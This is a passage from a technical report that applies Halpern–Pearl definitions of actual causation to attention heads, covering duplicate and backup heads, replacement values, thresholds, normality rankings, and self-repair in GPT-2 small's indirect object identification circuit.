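All three heads are on, for a total of 7 points. Turning off A leaves 4, and turning off B or C leaves 5, so no head is a but-for cause.

Each head is a cause under the original and updated definitions. For A, the witness is W = {B}, w = 0, x′ = 0. With B off, the total is 5 if A is on and 2 if it is off. For B, we turn off A instead, and the total is 4 with B on and 2 with it off. The same witness works for C. The updated definition gives the same result because leaving the other head on only raises the total.

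Under the modified definition, freezing the other heads doesn't help because they are already on, so we have to turn two heads off. The total is 2 without A and B, 2 without A and C, and 3 without B and C. Every pair is a cause, and each head belongs to two pairs, so A's larger contribution doesn't affect the result.

If two heads instead contribute 5 and 1, with the same threshold of 4, the large head is a but-for cause. The small head is not a cause under any definition, because it never changes whether the total meets the threshold. The total is at least 5 with the large head on and at most 1 with it off. The small head isn't part of a cause either, because the large head is a cause by itself.

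That depends on the heads being strictly on or off, whereas real activations are graded. Halpern gives a similar case in which two companies dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. If the first company could have dumped only 100 kilograms or none, the second is not a cause. If the first could also have dumped 50 kilograms, for example, the second is a cause under the original and updated definitions, but not under the modified one.

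The number of causes under the modified definition grows quickly with the number of voters. In the 17–2 election, changing any eight of the 17 winning votes turns the result into 9–10, and changing seven is not enough. Each of the 24,310 sets of eight winning votes is therefore a cause. The original and updated definitions give only 17 causes, one for each winning vote.

Those two definitions also have trouble with elections, in an example Halpern credits to Jonathan Livengood. Suppose a candidate wins 17–2, and a third candidate is available but receives no votes. The two people who voted for the loser then become causes of the winner's victory. In the contingency where eight of the winner's supporters switch to the third candidate, the count is 9–2–8, and if one of the loser's supporters also switches, it is a 9–1–9 tie. Halpern reports that the modified definition does not count the loser's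 supporters as causes.

A language model chooses among thousands of tokens, so a head that raised the logit of "John" could likewise count as a cause of "Mary" ranking first, because it might have raised "Peter" instead. Defining the effect as a positive logit difference between "Mary" and "John" excludes "Peter" and every other token from the comparison.

The table gathers the verdicts. "Part" is short for "part of a cause".

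| Network | Event | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A ∨ B, both on | either head on | cause | cause | part |
| Y = A ∧ B, both on | either head on | cause | cause | cause |
| B = ¬P, Y = P ∨ B, P on | primary head on | cause | cause | cause |
| B = ¬P, Y = P ∨ B, P on | backup silent | no | no | no |
| Y = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, only B off | A on | cause | no | no |
| Y = S ∨ ¬D, S on, D silent | suppressor on | cause | cause | part |
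| Points 3, 2, 2; threshold 4 | any head on | cause | cause | part |
| Points 5, 1; threshold 4 | large head on | cause | cause | cause |
| Points 5, 1; threshold 4 | small head on | no | no | no |

### Is it enough to be part of a cause?

As with the two matches, only the modified definition distinguishes between the first two rows of the table. The difference matters to someone who wants to change the output, because disabling one head is enough in the "and" network, while both must be disabled in the "or" network.

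A flat list of all heads that belong to some cause loses this advantage, because it would contain A and B for both networks. A researcher who uses the modified definition should report each cause as a set of heads, since the grouping distinguishes the two networks.

Under this definition, neither duplicate head is a cause by itself. Andreas and Günther find this unacceptable in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks break a window at the same instant, each could truthfully tell a court that their own throw made no difference, but we would still hold both responsible for the damage. Halpern answers that what we call "causes" in ordinary language are often parts of causes. Andreas and Günther reply that anyone who says this still has to explain what it is to be a part.

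They also find that a pair of events is a cause when either event would have been enough, but not when both were necessary. This asymmetry is odd because, in the second case, it seems natural to say that the two events together brought about the effect.

Philosophers disagreed about duplicate causes long before the modified definition. As Andreas and Günther recount, David Lewis thought it clear only that two such causes have equal claims, so that both or neither must count, and he was content to let the best overall theory decide. James Woodward, and later L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, answered that by common sense both are causes. Dmitri Gallow, who has a more recent theory, is inclined to say that duplicates cause the effect only jointly. Andreas and Günther point out that his formal definition doesn't express this, since under it every member of the joint cause is a cause without qualification.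 Sarmiento and colleagues still describe the expected verdicts in such cases as disputed. Their example is a firing squad, which deliberately uses overdetermination to dilute responsibility.

The argument about the court is weak for attention heads, since nobody needs to decide which head to blame, but the modified definition can still be misunderstood. Under it, "Head A is not a cause" is true whether A is a duplicate that wrote the right name or a backup that did nothing. A reader who doesn't know the definition will think A did nothing. If A is a duplicate, it is safer to say that A is part of a cause and to name the other part.

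Even then, "part of a cause" covers different roles. The duplicate head, the idle suppressor and the head that adds 2 points to a total of 7 all have the same three entries in the table. To tell them apart, one has to check whether the other member of the pair was active and how many such pairs there are.

Degree of responsibility, which Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced in 2004, gives each candidate a score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values we must change before the effect depends on the candidate. Each of two duplicate heads gets 1/2, and each winning voter in the 17–2 election gets 1/8. The primary head with a silent backup gets 1, because freezing the backup at its actual value doesn't count as a change. The small head with 1 point gets 0. But the idle suppressor also gets 1/2, so the score doesn't distinguish it from a duplicate head.

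### Switches and threats that cancel themselves

Andreas and Günther object more broadly to the whole method of testing for dependence while holding other variables fixed. They argue that whatever allows the method to handle preemption also makes it give wrong verdicts in other cases, and that this is a problem of principle.

Their main example is a railway switch. An engineer flips it, and a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left-hand one. The tracks meet again further on, so the train arrives either way. Flipping the switch, they say, did not cause the arrival. A network could contain something similar. Suppose an early head F determines which of two later heads, R and L, writes the name:

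R = F
L = ¬F
Y = R ∨ L

F is on, so R writes the name and L writes nothing. If F were off, L would write the same name. F = 1 is still a cause of the right answer under all three definitions, because if we hold L at 0 and turn F off, neither head writes anything.

In a model this simple, one cannot reject this verdict and keep the one about the primary head and its backup. If we leave out R and let F act on the output directly, the equations become L = ¬F and Y = F ∨ L. These are the equations for P and B with different letters, so if P is a cause, F is too.

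Another of their examples is a boulder that rolls toward a hiker, who sees it coming and ducks. The boulder's fall created the danger and also prompted the ducking that removed it, so it seems wrong to say that the fall caused the hiker to escape unhurt. For the network version, let F activate both a distractor and the suppressor that cancels it:

D = F
S = F
Y = S ∨ ¬D

Without F there would have been no distraction, and the network would still have preferred the right name. But if we hold the distractor on and turn F off, the suppressor turns off too and the network prefers the wrong name. F = 1 is therefore again a cause under all three definitions. Halpern discusses a story of the same kind, in which the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote, and concedes that no variant of the definition can deal with it on its own.

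His solution, developed with Hitchcock, is to accept a witness only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as what actually happened. A distractor that is on when nothing activated it violates the model's equations. If that counts as less normal, F is no longer a cause in either network. Andreas and Günther grant this but point out that the usual treatment of preemption relies on the same kind of witness. To show that P is a cause, we kept the backup silent while P was off, which also violates an equation.

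With this restriction, P is no longer a cause by itself under the modified definition. In the version where H supplies the backup, the cause is the pair P = 1 ∧ H = 1, because turning both off removes the effect without violating an equation. H is part of a cause even though nothing it wrote reached the output through the backup. The updated definition avoids this result, as Andreas and Günther acknowledge for the rock-throwing story. It allows H to be turned off as a contingency while the backup follows its own equation.

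A rule against witnesses that break equations is also questionable for networks, because freezing a head overrides its equation on purpose. The rule would therefore exclude the experiment that distinguishes a primary head from an idle one.

Defenders can also question the model. Halpern shows that the verdict on the switch depends heavily on the choice of variables. If a single variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause under any of the definitions. If two variables instead record whether each track is blocked, it is a cause under the original and updated definitions but not under the modified one. With separate variables for the train being on the left track and on the right track, it is a cause under all three. Halpern and Pearl regard this kind of dependence as an advantage because it directs the argument to which model describes the situation better.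 Questioning the model is a weaker reply for R and L, because they are separate heads in the network however they are modeled.

Extra variables are easier to defend in a case that philosophers call trumping. A major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!", and a corporal, who obeys the higher rank, charges. Suppose that a later head similarly reads from A when A is active and from B only otherwise:

Y = A ∨ (B ∧ ¬A)

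This is true in exactly the same cases as A ∨ B, so A and B get the same verdict under each definition, although the later head ignored B. Andreas and Günther count this against the definitions because they want a definition to give the right answer without variables that the story doesn't mention. But if we add a variable R = B ∧ ¬A for what the later head took from B, the effect becomes Y = A ∨ R. The equations are now the same as those for a primary head with a backup that has its own input, so A is a cause under all three definitions and B under none. Such a variable may look contrived in a story about soldiers, but in a transformer it corresponds to how much the later head attends to the position where B wrote, which can be measured.

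The switch remains the hardest case for the defenders. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the most one can do is show that a definition is useful. By that standard, calling F a cause is tolerable, because F did determine that R wrote the name, and freezing L reveals the route from F through R to the output. It is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the output would have been different without F. The but-for test checks this directly, and a researcher can report both results.

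Andreas and Günther prefer to give up tests of this kind. They first suspend judgement about whether the effect occurs, then ask whether assuming the cause would lead us to infer the effect. They report that under this definition each of two duplicates counts as a cause, but the railway switch does not. An earlier definition of theirs also removes information but keeps a counterfactual test. Beckers traces its problems to a non-standard definition of causal models and concludes that it is "damaged beyond repair". His criticism concerns that earlier definition and does not refute their objection about switches.

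## How verdicts depend on the chosen variables, values and effect

Every verdict under the Halpern–Pearl definitions depends on how the model describes the situation. In the railway example, whether flipping the switch caused the train to arrive depended on how the model described the tracks. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and experiments can check those equations. But the choice of variables is partly subjective. For example, a traffic engineer may blame an accident on the design of the road while a sociologist blames the pub where the driver got drunk, and both answers are reasonable.

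Someone analysing a network must choose the variables, the values they may take, the value that counts as a head's absence, and the event to explain. Any of these choices can change the verdict, even if the weights and the prompt stay the same. The network examples below and their verdicts are original to this report, except where a source is cited.

### Variables for how the effect came about

When lightning and a match could each have burned down the forest, only the two together are a cause under the modified definition. Halpern enlarges this model with three variables for how the fire started. L is 1 if lightning strikes, M is 1 if the arsonist drops a match, and F is 1 if the forest burns:

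OL = L ∧ ¬M
OM = M ∧ ¬L
LM = L ∧ M
F = OL ∨ OM ∨ LM

OL means "lightning only", OM means "match only" and LM means "both". In the actual context, LM is 1 and the other two are 0. If we remove the lightning, OM turns on and the forest still burns. But if we remove the lightning and freeze OM at its actual value of 0, there is no fire. So under the modified definition, the lightning is now a cause by itself, and so is the match. Halpern considers this result desirable, because including the mechanism in the model suggests that we care about it, and without the lightning the fire would have started by a different mechanism.

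Something similar can happen downstream of two duplicate heads, A and B. Suppose a later MLP has three neurons: OA fires when only A does, OB when only B does, and AB when both do. Any one of them firing is enough to put the right name ahead. The table shows the modified definition's verdicts for different choices of variables.

| Neurons in the model | Equation for Y | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
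| none | A ∨ B | part | part |
| OA, OB and AB | OA ∨ OB ∨ AB | cause | cause |
| OB only | A ∨ OB | cause | no |
| OA only | OA ∨ B | no | cause |

All four rows describe the same network. If we leave a neuron out, its equation becomes part of the equation for Y. With only OB in the model, B looks like a backup that A kept from acting, so B is not a cause under the other two definitions either.

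Halpern accepts the corresponding verdict for the fire. He writes that if we care only about whether lightning was a cause, we would add only the "match only" variable, and the match then isn't even part of a cause. This is less convincing for a network, where all three neurons exist and the analyst has left two of them out. The full list of variables is easier to defend, and with it both heads are causes.

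Adding downstream variables doesn't always turn parts of a cause into separate causes. If the new variable only counts the active heads, as the voting machine counts votes, then T = A + B, and Y = 1 if T is at least 1. Y stays at 1 when we remove A, whether or not we freeze T at 2, so each head is still only part of a cause. The neuron OB made a difference because it was inactive and would have turned on without A, so freezing it in its inactive state made Y depend on A. Two heads that simply add to the residual stream are like the voters, and become separate causes only if some later component responds to a particular combination of them.

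Halpern and Hitchcock suggest testing whether a model has enough variables by adding more, one at a time. If the verdict eventually stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it settled. If it keeps alternating, one could fairly object to stopping at any particular model. Their intuition is that a new variable matters only when it creates a new path. Adding a variable for a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire changes nothing, but the variable for Billy's hit creates a second path from Suzy's throw to the bottle. Likewise, OB creates a path from A to the output through a neuron that responds to B. Halpern and Hitchcock left the exact mathematical conditions to future work.

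### Heads, neurons, features or the whole stream

The analyst must also decide how finely to divide the network. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the logit difference and the rest of the network contributes −6.5, for a total of 3.5. If we treat the ten neurons as one variable, turning it off changes the total to −6.5, so that variable is a but-for cause. If each neuron is a separate variable, we have to turn off four to make the total negative. Under the modified definition, each of the 210 sets of four neurons is then a cause, and a single neuron is only part of a cause. Under the original and updated definitions, each neuron is a cause by itself.

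At the coarse extreme, a single variable could stand for the residual stream at all positions between two layers. Later layers receive no other input, so if we replace the stream with one from a same-length prompt that the model answers with "John", the model will answer "John". The stream is therefore a but-for cause of "Mary", but we learn very little from that. Mueller writes that the whole residual vector can serve as a bottleneck through which all information passes, but that it is hard to interpret. He sees no reason to expect such bottlenecks among neurons, heads or learned features.

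Learned features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few interpretable parts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared a layer's vectors with their reconstructions from such features. The two distributions differed by more than the natural one differed from itself in a baseline comparison. A causal model that uses these features as variables therefore describes a slightly different network unless it also has a variable for the reconstruction error.

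Halpern and Hitchcock warn against putting logically related variables in the same causal model, so we shouldn't include every variable we can define. If one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another whether she says it loudly, we can't set the first to "no" and the second to "yes". Similarly, a model shouldn't contain both a head's output vector and one coordinate of that vector, because we can't set the vector to zero while keeping the coordinate at 2.

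The opposite mistake is to combine independent possibilities in one variable. If a single variable is 1 when Suzy's rock hits and 0 when Billy's does, the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw under any contingency. A variable for "which head wrote the name", with only the values A and B, has the same flaw, since both heads or neither might write it.

### Values the other components may take

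Once we have the variables, we need to decide which values a contingency may give them. Halpern's two polluters, who dump 100 and 60 kilograms into a river, show how much this matters. The verdicts depend on the amount that is enough to kill the fish:

| Lethal amount | Company with 100 kg | Company with 60 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | cause under all three | cause under all three |
| 80 kg | cause under all three | modified: no; original and updated: depends on what the other could dump |
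| 50 kg | original and updated: cause; modified: part | original and updated: cause; modified: part |

At 80 kilograms, the smaller polluter is a cause under the original and updated definitions if the larger one could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms. Halpern isn't sure what the right answer is. The law would typically call the smaller polluter a contributing cause, but he questions whether its status as a cause should depend on amounts the larger one never dumped.

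We can set a head in a network to any value. In the earlier example, a large head added 5 points, a small head added 1, and the threshold was 4. The small head was not a cause when each head could only be on or off. If we can also set the large head to 3.5, the total is 4.5 with the small head and 3.5 without it, so the small head is a cause under the original and updated definitions. The same is true of a head that adds only 0.01 points, because we can set the large head to 3.995. With no limit on values, every head that adds anything to the score is a cause under these definitions.

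But the large head may always contribute either about 5 or about 0 on real prompts. The verdict on the small head would then depend on a state that no prompt produces. This is a practical concern, since Grant and colleagues cite patching experiments that multiply feature values by as much as 15.

The modified definition avoids this trick because it keeps the large head at its actual value, but its verdicts also depend on the available values. Dyrkolbotn shows this with a poisoning in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a full one. Jane's only alternative is to give nothing, and in one model Julie's only alternative is to give half a dose. Bob would still have died if only one of them had given less, because Julie's full dose is lethal by itself and two half doses add up to a lethal one. He would have survived only if both had given less, so the two doses together are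 a cause and Jane's is part of it.

The other model differs only in that Julie could also have given nothing. Her dose is now a but-for cause, since Jane's half would not have killed Bob. The pair of doses is therefore no longer minimal, so Jane's dose isn't even part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn asks why Jane's status should depend on options that Julie didn't take. A defender can reply that the definition identifies the smallest changes that would have prevented the death, and these depend on the available options. Dyrkolbotn admits that theories based on difference-making typically have to tolerate some dependence of this kind when a lack of alternatives makes the outcome unavoidable, but he sees no reason to accept more than that.

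### What counts as a head's absence

Julie's options correspond to a choice researchers make whenever they remove a head. They can replace its output with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt.

Suppose head A writes whichever name the sentence calls for, while head B favours "Mary" over "John" on almost every prompt. On the prompt to be explained, A adds 2 to the logit difference, B adds 4 and the rest of the network adds −3, so the total is 3. On average, A adds 0.5 and B adds 3.5. On a prompt that calls for "John", A adds −2 and B adds 3. The heads don't affect each other, and each may take only its actual value or its replacement value.

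| Replacement | Total, A replaced | Total, B replaced | Total, both replaced | Cause of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | −1 | −3 | B |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | neither |
| Value from the "John" prompt | −1 | 2 | −2 | A |

The three definitions agree in every row, but the verdict changes completely with the replacement values. Replacing B's output with zero removes its standing preference for "Mary". Using values from the "John" prompt keeps most of that preference and reverses what A writes. With average values, "Mary" stays ahead even if we replace both heads, so neither head can be a cause or part of one.

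Mueller writes that researchers generally don't consider zero a principled choice, except for units whose default value is 0, such as sparse autoencoder features. The average depends on which prompts are used to compute it. Mueller mentions a sample of general text, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same form. No replacement value is right for every purpose, so a claim that a head caused an output is incomplete unless it includes the value used. The value from a similar prompt on which the model said "John" is the natural contrast if we want to know why it said "Mary" here, but it can mislead us, as it does for B, if we want to know whether the model needs the head's output at all.

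### Where to put the threshold

The logit difference is a number, but the definitions apply to events that either happen or don't. We therefore need a threshold. Take again two heads that each add 2, with −1 from the rest of the network, so that the total is 3 with both heads, 1 with one and −1 with neither. If the effect is "the logit difference is greater than t", the verdicts are:

| Threshold t | Original and updated | Modified |
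|---|---|---|
| below −1 | no cause | no cause |
| from −1 to just below 1 | each head is a cause | only the pair is a cause |
| from 1 to just below 3 | each head is a cause | each head is a cause |
| 3 or more | the effect did not happen | the effect did not happen |

With t = 0, the effect is that "Mary" is more probable than "John". Either head alone is enough to produce this effect, so each is only part of a cause. With t = 2, the effect is that "Mary" is more than about seven times as probable as "John". Both heads are necessary for this effect, so each is a cause. The verdict changes only because the second effect describes the output more strictly.

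A logit difference of zero is a natural threshold if the model always outputs the token with the higher score, but not if it samples tokens according to their probabilities. If we define the effect as a logit difference of exactly 3, every head that adds anything to the difference is a but-for cause.

The effect also determines how finely we have to describe a head's values. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a stuck door that opens only if someone pushes hard. A yes-or-no variable for a hard push is enough to explain why the door opened. But if any push sets off an alarm, we need three values: no push, a normal push and a hard push. Similarly, treating a head as on or off may be enough to explain which name scores higher, but not by how much.

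### Ranking contingencies by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, formalize the rule that a witness must be at least as normal as what actually happened. They rank worlds, where a world assigns a value to every endogenous variable and need not satisfy the equations, and write s ⪰ s′ when s is at least as normal as s′. AC2(a) then also requires that s ⪰ s′, where s is the world that results from setting X to x′ and W to w, and s′ is the actual world. If the two worlds are incomparable, the contingency fails this condition.

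"Normal" can mean common, permitted by law or morality, or in line with how something like a heart or an engine is supposed to work. Ranking states by normality doesn't change the equations, so people can disagree about what is normal and still agree about what would happen under each intervention.

One of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples from 2011 carries over well to networks. A hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to Billy forgets to treat him. Billy would have recovered if any of the 100 had treated him, so by the but-for test, all 100 omissions caused his continued illness. When normality is also considered, only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause, because a world where that doctor treats Billy is more normal than the actual one, while a world where another doctor treats him is less normal.

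Suppose GPT-2 small predicts the wrong name. Many of its 144 heads could have prevented this by writing the right name strongly enough. If only one of them usually does so on such sentences, a ranking based on the heads' usual behavior identifies that head's failure to write the right name as a cause.

The same ranking works badly for correct answers. Suppose two duplicate heads are both active on nearly every sentence of a certain form. The witness for either one is the world where both are off, which is much rarer than the actual world and so fails the new condition. Neither head is a cause, and neither is the pair. Researchers usually want to explain why a model gets an ordinary sentence right, although Halpern notes that we might not need a cause for something we expected all along.

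A looser rule would be to allow any activation that the component takes on some natural prompt, whether or not it is as common as the actual one. This would exclude a value of 3.995 if the large head never contributes anything close to it. However, it would still allow the idle suppressor's witness, which switches on a distractor that was off, because the distractor is on for some natural prompts. Halpern argued in 2008 that no fixed list of far-fetched contingencies can solve this kind of problem, and that we have to compare a contingency with what actually happened. Natural activations can therefore limit the allowed values, but they don't replace the ranking.

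### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Even as a limit, the rule has a gap, because individually natural values can form an unnatural combination. Grant and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r in the plane, centred at the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. Their general proof covers every shape except boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

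The modified definition also creates unnatural combinations, even though it freezes variables only at their actual values. To show that a primary head P is a cause, we turn P off and keep its backup B off. Each head may be off on many natural prompts, but no natural prompt turns both off, because B normally turns on when P is off. We can't solve this by requiring the whole state to be natural, because a head's output depends on earlier layers. If we change the output and leave those layers alone, we almost always create a state that no prompt produces.

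Such states can give the wrong impression of how the network works. Suppose head C writes the right name, and a component Q blocks it only when P and B are both off:

B = ¬P
Q = ¬P ∧ ¬B
Y = C ∧ ¬Q

C and P are both on. B turns on whenever P is off, so Q never fires on any prompt and the output follows C. But if we freeze B at 0 and turn P off, Q fires and the right name loses. P = 1 is therefore a cause under all three definitions, although P makes no difference to the output on any prompt. Freezing Q as well would remove this dependence, but the definitions require only one witness.

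Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways like Q. Other departures are harmless. For example, if a later layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then adding v to h doesn't change the result. Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim, because v could still mislead someone who studies the individual weights in W. The two kinds are hard to tell apart in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network we don't know which interventions succeed for the right reason, so there is no ground truth for checking a method.

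Halpern and Hitchcock propose grading each cause by its most normal witness, which we could do instead of banning unnatural witnesses. A head that is a but-for cause when we replace its value with one from a similar prompt would usually get a higher grade than a primary head that counts as a cause only when we silence its backup. The grade wouldn't distinguish that primary head from P in the example with Q, since both tests turn off P and B together. To distinguish them, we have to check whether any later component, like Q, is active during the test in a way that never occurs on natural prompts.

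## Redundant heads in real language models

GPT-2 small contains heads that resemble several of the small networks above. The best-studied are involved in indirect object identification (IOI), the task of finishing a sentence with the name that has occurred only once, like "Mary" in the example with John and the store. Experiments on these heads mostly measure how far an average score falls when heads are missing. The papers don't report Halpern–Pearl verdicts, so the ones below are inferred from the published numbers.

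### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Four S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) carry this information to the last position, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then copy "Mary" to the output (9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting both from 0). Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model avoid large losses when it is wrong.

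Removing a head here means replacing its output with its average over sentences that contain no repeated name, so the average keeps the grammar but not the information about which name is right.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the average logit difference of 3.56 fell by only 5%, because other heads now wrote "Mary" instead. They picked out eight heads whose direct effect on the logit difference was above 2% after the removal, and called them backup name movers. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the rest, two copy both names, one mostly copies "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. After the removal, one of the two negative name movers lowered the logit difference less than before, and the other, head 10.7, began to raise it.

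On a typical sentence, then, the three name movers together are not a but-for cause of "Mary" ranking above "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on sentences where the two names had swapped roles, the name movers copied "John" instead, and the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. On a typical sentence, the four S-inhibition heads therefore pass the but-for test as a group. Some or all of them must form a cause under the modified definition, and each head in that cause is a cause by itself under the other two definitions.

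The comparison is slightly biased against the name movers, because their replacement values were neutral, while those of the S-inhibition heads favoured "John". The choice of replacement also had a large effect on the result for the S-inhibition heads, whose output contains information about both the repeated name and its position. When Wang and colleagues reversed only the position, the difference fell to −0.99, but when they reversed only the name, it was 1.77.

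Two of their other tests resemble the search for a contingency. In one, they justified including each head in the circuit by first removing a chosen set of other heads, then checking whether removing that head changed the score. Each removal changed it by at least 1% of the original logit difference. AC2(a) also lets us remove other heads first, but removing the head being tested must then make the effect disappear, which is a much larger change than 1%.

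The second test compared the circuit with the whole model after removing the same heads from both. The two scores stayed close when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class, but a greedy search found sets for which the scores differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The 26 heads therefore don't include every variable that a witness might need.

### Compensation by later layers and by normalisation

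Wang and colleagues guessed that backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They removed one attention layer at a time and saw another layer compensate, though each removal affected only a few later layers. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely token. If an earlier layer no longer raises that score, such an MLP may lower it less, which can offset part of the drop without any backup.

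Researchers now call all of this self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) gives the measure that Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda introduced:

change in logit difference ≈ −(direct effect of the head) + self-repair

If a head directly adds 2 points to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, self-repair is 1.5. The amount isn't fixed. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that the self-repair of head 9.9 grew steadily and then changed abruptly during fine-tuning on IOI sentences.

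Some self-repair doesn't involve other heads. If we remove a head that made the final vector larger, GPT-2's normalisation divides the remaining contributions by a smaller number, which makes them larger. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed part of self-repair to this effect and part to a small number of MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is removed. According to Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

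In two recent experiments, normalisation accounted for little of the response. Ahmad and colleagues studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the IOI task and removed the name movers while keeping all the normalisation divisors at their values from the intact run. The importance of the backups still grew about 80% as much as it had when the divisors could change. The two percentages measure different things on different tasks, so they don't conflict.

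The final normalisation has little effect on which name gets the higher logit. Dividing a logit difference by a positive number can't change its sign, so this kind of repair can't put "Mary" back ahead of "John", except through a fixed offset that GPT-2 adds after the division. Rescaling can change the verdict if the effect is defined as, say, a logit difference above 2. GPT-2 also normalises the input to each layer, where a change of scale can alter what later heads do.

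### Which backups react

The label "backup" suggests that a head contributes only when the name movers fail. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested this on 1,000 pairs of prompts. They measured how much the logit difference fell when they replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, both with the name movers intact and with them replaced. A negative number in the table means that the head lowered the logit difference.

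| Head | Effect with name movers | Effect without them | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.10 | — | within about 0.02 of the same | additive voting |
| 10.2 | +0.05 | +0.31 | partly active backup |
| 10.6 | — | 0.10 higher | backup that grows slightly |
| 11.9 | — | 0.07 higher | backup that grows slightly |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | +0.24 | opposes, then helps |
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | −1.25 | +0.27 | opposes, then helps |

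Oddly, three of the four heads that most resemble name movers contribute about the same amount whether or not the name movers are removed. The verdicts on heads whose contributions add up therefore apply to these three.

Head 9.0 gets its input from layers 0 to 8, and the name movers are all in layers 9 and 10, so removing them can't change its output. The same is true of 9.7, another of the eight backups. Neither head can be a backup in the sense of preemption, and if their effect on the logits changes, the reason must be what later layers do with their output. Removing 9.6 or 9.9 can change the output of the backups in layer 10, but removing 10.0 can't, because it runs in parallel with them.

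Head 11.2 helps "Mary" after the name movers are removed, but in the intact run it helped "John". Under all three definitions, only the value a head actually had can be a cause. Since the actual output of 11.2 made "Mary" less likely to win, that output isn't a cause of "Mary" winning.

Backup heads may also respond to a removal indirectly, through other components. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M, an open language model, in which ten retrieval heads were removed one by one. Retrieval heads fetch information from earlier in the prompt. As more were removed, the backup heads responded more strongly, and other heads that had been suppressing the copied token almost stopped doing so. The experimenters then left the retrieval heads in place but removed their direct contribution from the input of selected later heads. The suppressing heads still reacted,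 but the backups did not increase their contribution, so the direct connection alone can't explain why backups react to a full removal. A causal model that contains only the retrieval heads and their backups would omit the components between them.

### When a backup is already partly active

Many real backups are partly active while the primary head is working and become more active once it is gone. They fall between pure preemption, where the backup is silent until the primary head is gone, and pure overdetermination, where it is equally active with and without the primary head. Wang and colleagues noticed that the heads that contributed most after the knockout had already made a small positive contribution before it. Gong and colleagues found that the eight backups together added 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed.

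Suppose a primary head P adds 3 points and the rest of the network adds −1. A backup head B adds b points while P is on and 2 points when P is off. The right name wins if the total is positive. Removing P alone leaves 2 − 1 = 1, so the right name still wins and P is not a but-for cause, whatever the value of b. If we remove P but hold B at its actual contribution, the total is b − 1.

| b | Total without P, B frozen | Original and updated | Modified |
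|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure preemption) | −1 | P is a cause, B is not | P is a cause, B is not |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | P is a cause; B is one only if P could have had a suitable value in between | P is a cause, B is not |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | P and B are each a cause | only the pair is a cause |
| 2 (pure overdetermination) | 1 | P and B are each a cause | only the pair is a cause |

The verdict changes when b, the backup's actual contribution, exceeds 1, because it then outweighs the −1 from the rest of the network. A partly active backup counts much like a silent one when b is below 1 and like a duplicate when b is above 1.

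This test doesn't depend on how much the backup grows. If B rose to 5 points instead of 2 after P's removal, every verdict in the table would be the same. Most self-repair experiments measure this growth. It explains why the but-for test fails, but to classify the backup under the modified definition, we need to know how much it contributed on the intact prompt, how much the rest of the network contributed, and where the threshold lies. Under the original and updated definitions, we also need to know which other values the heads could have had. For instance, with b at 0.5, setting P to 0.75 gives a total of 0.25 with B and −0.25 without it, so B becomes a cause if we allow P to take that value.

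Gong and colleagues also ran the freezing test. The average logit difference was 2.57 in the intact model and 2.29 without the name movers. Holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered it by a further 0.57, to 1.72. If we treat these averages as coming from one prompt, and the three name movers as a single variable, whether the name movers count as a cause depends on the threshold.

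| Effect | Without name movers | Backups also frozen | Name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference above 0 | still happens | still happens | this witness fails |
| Difference above 2 | still happens | doesn't happen | cause under all three definitions |
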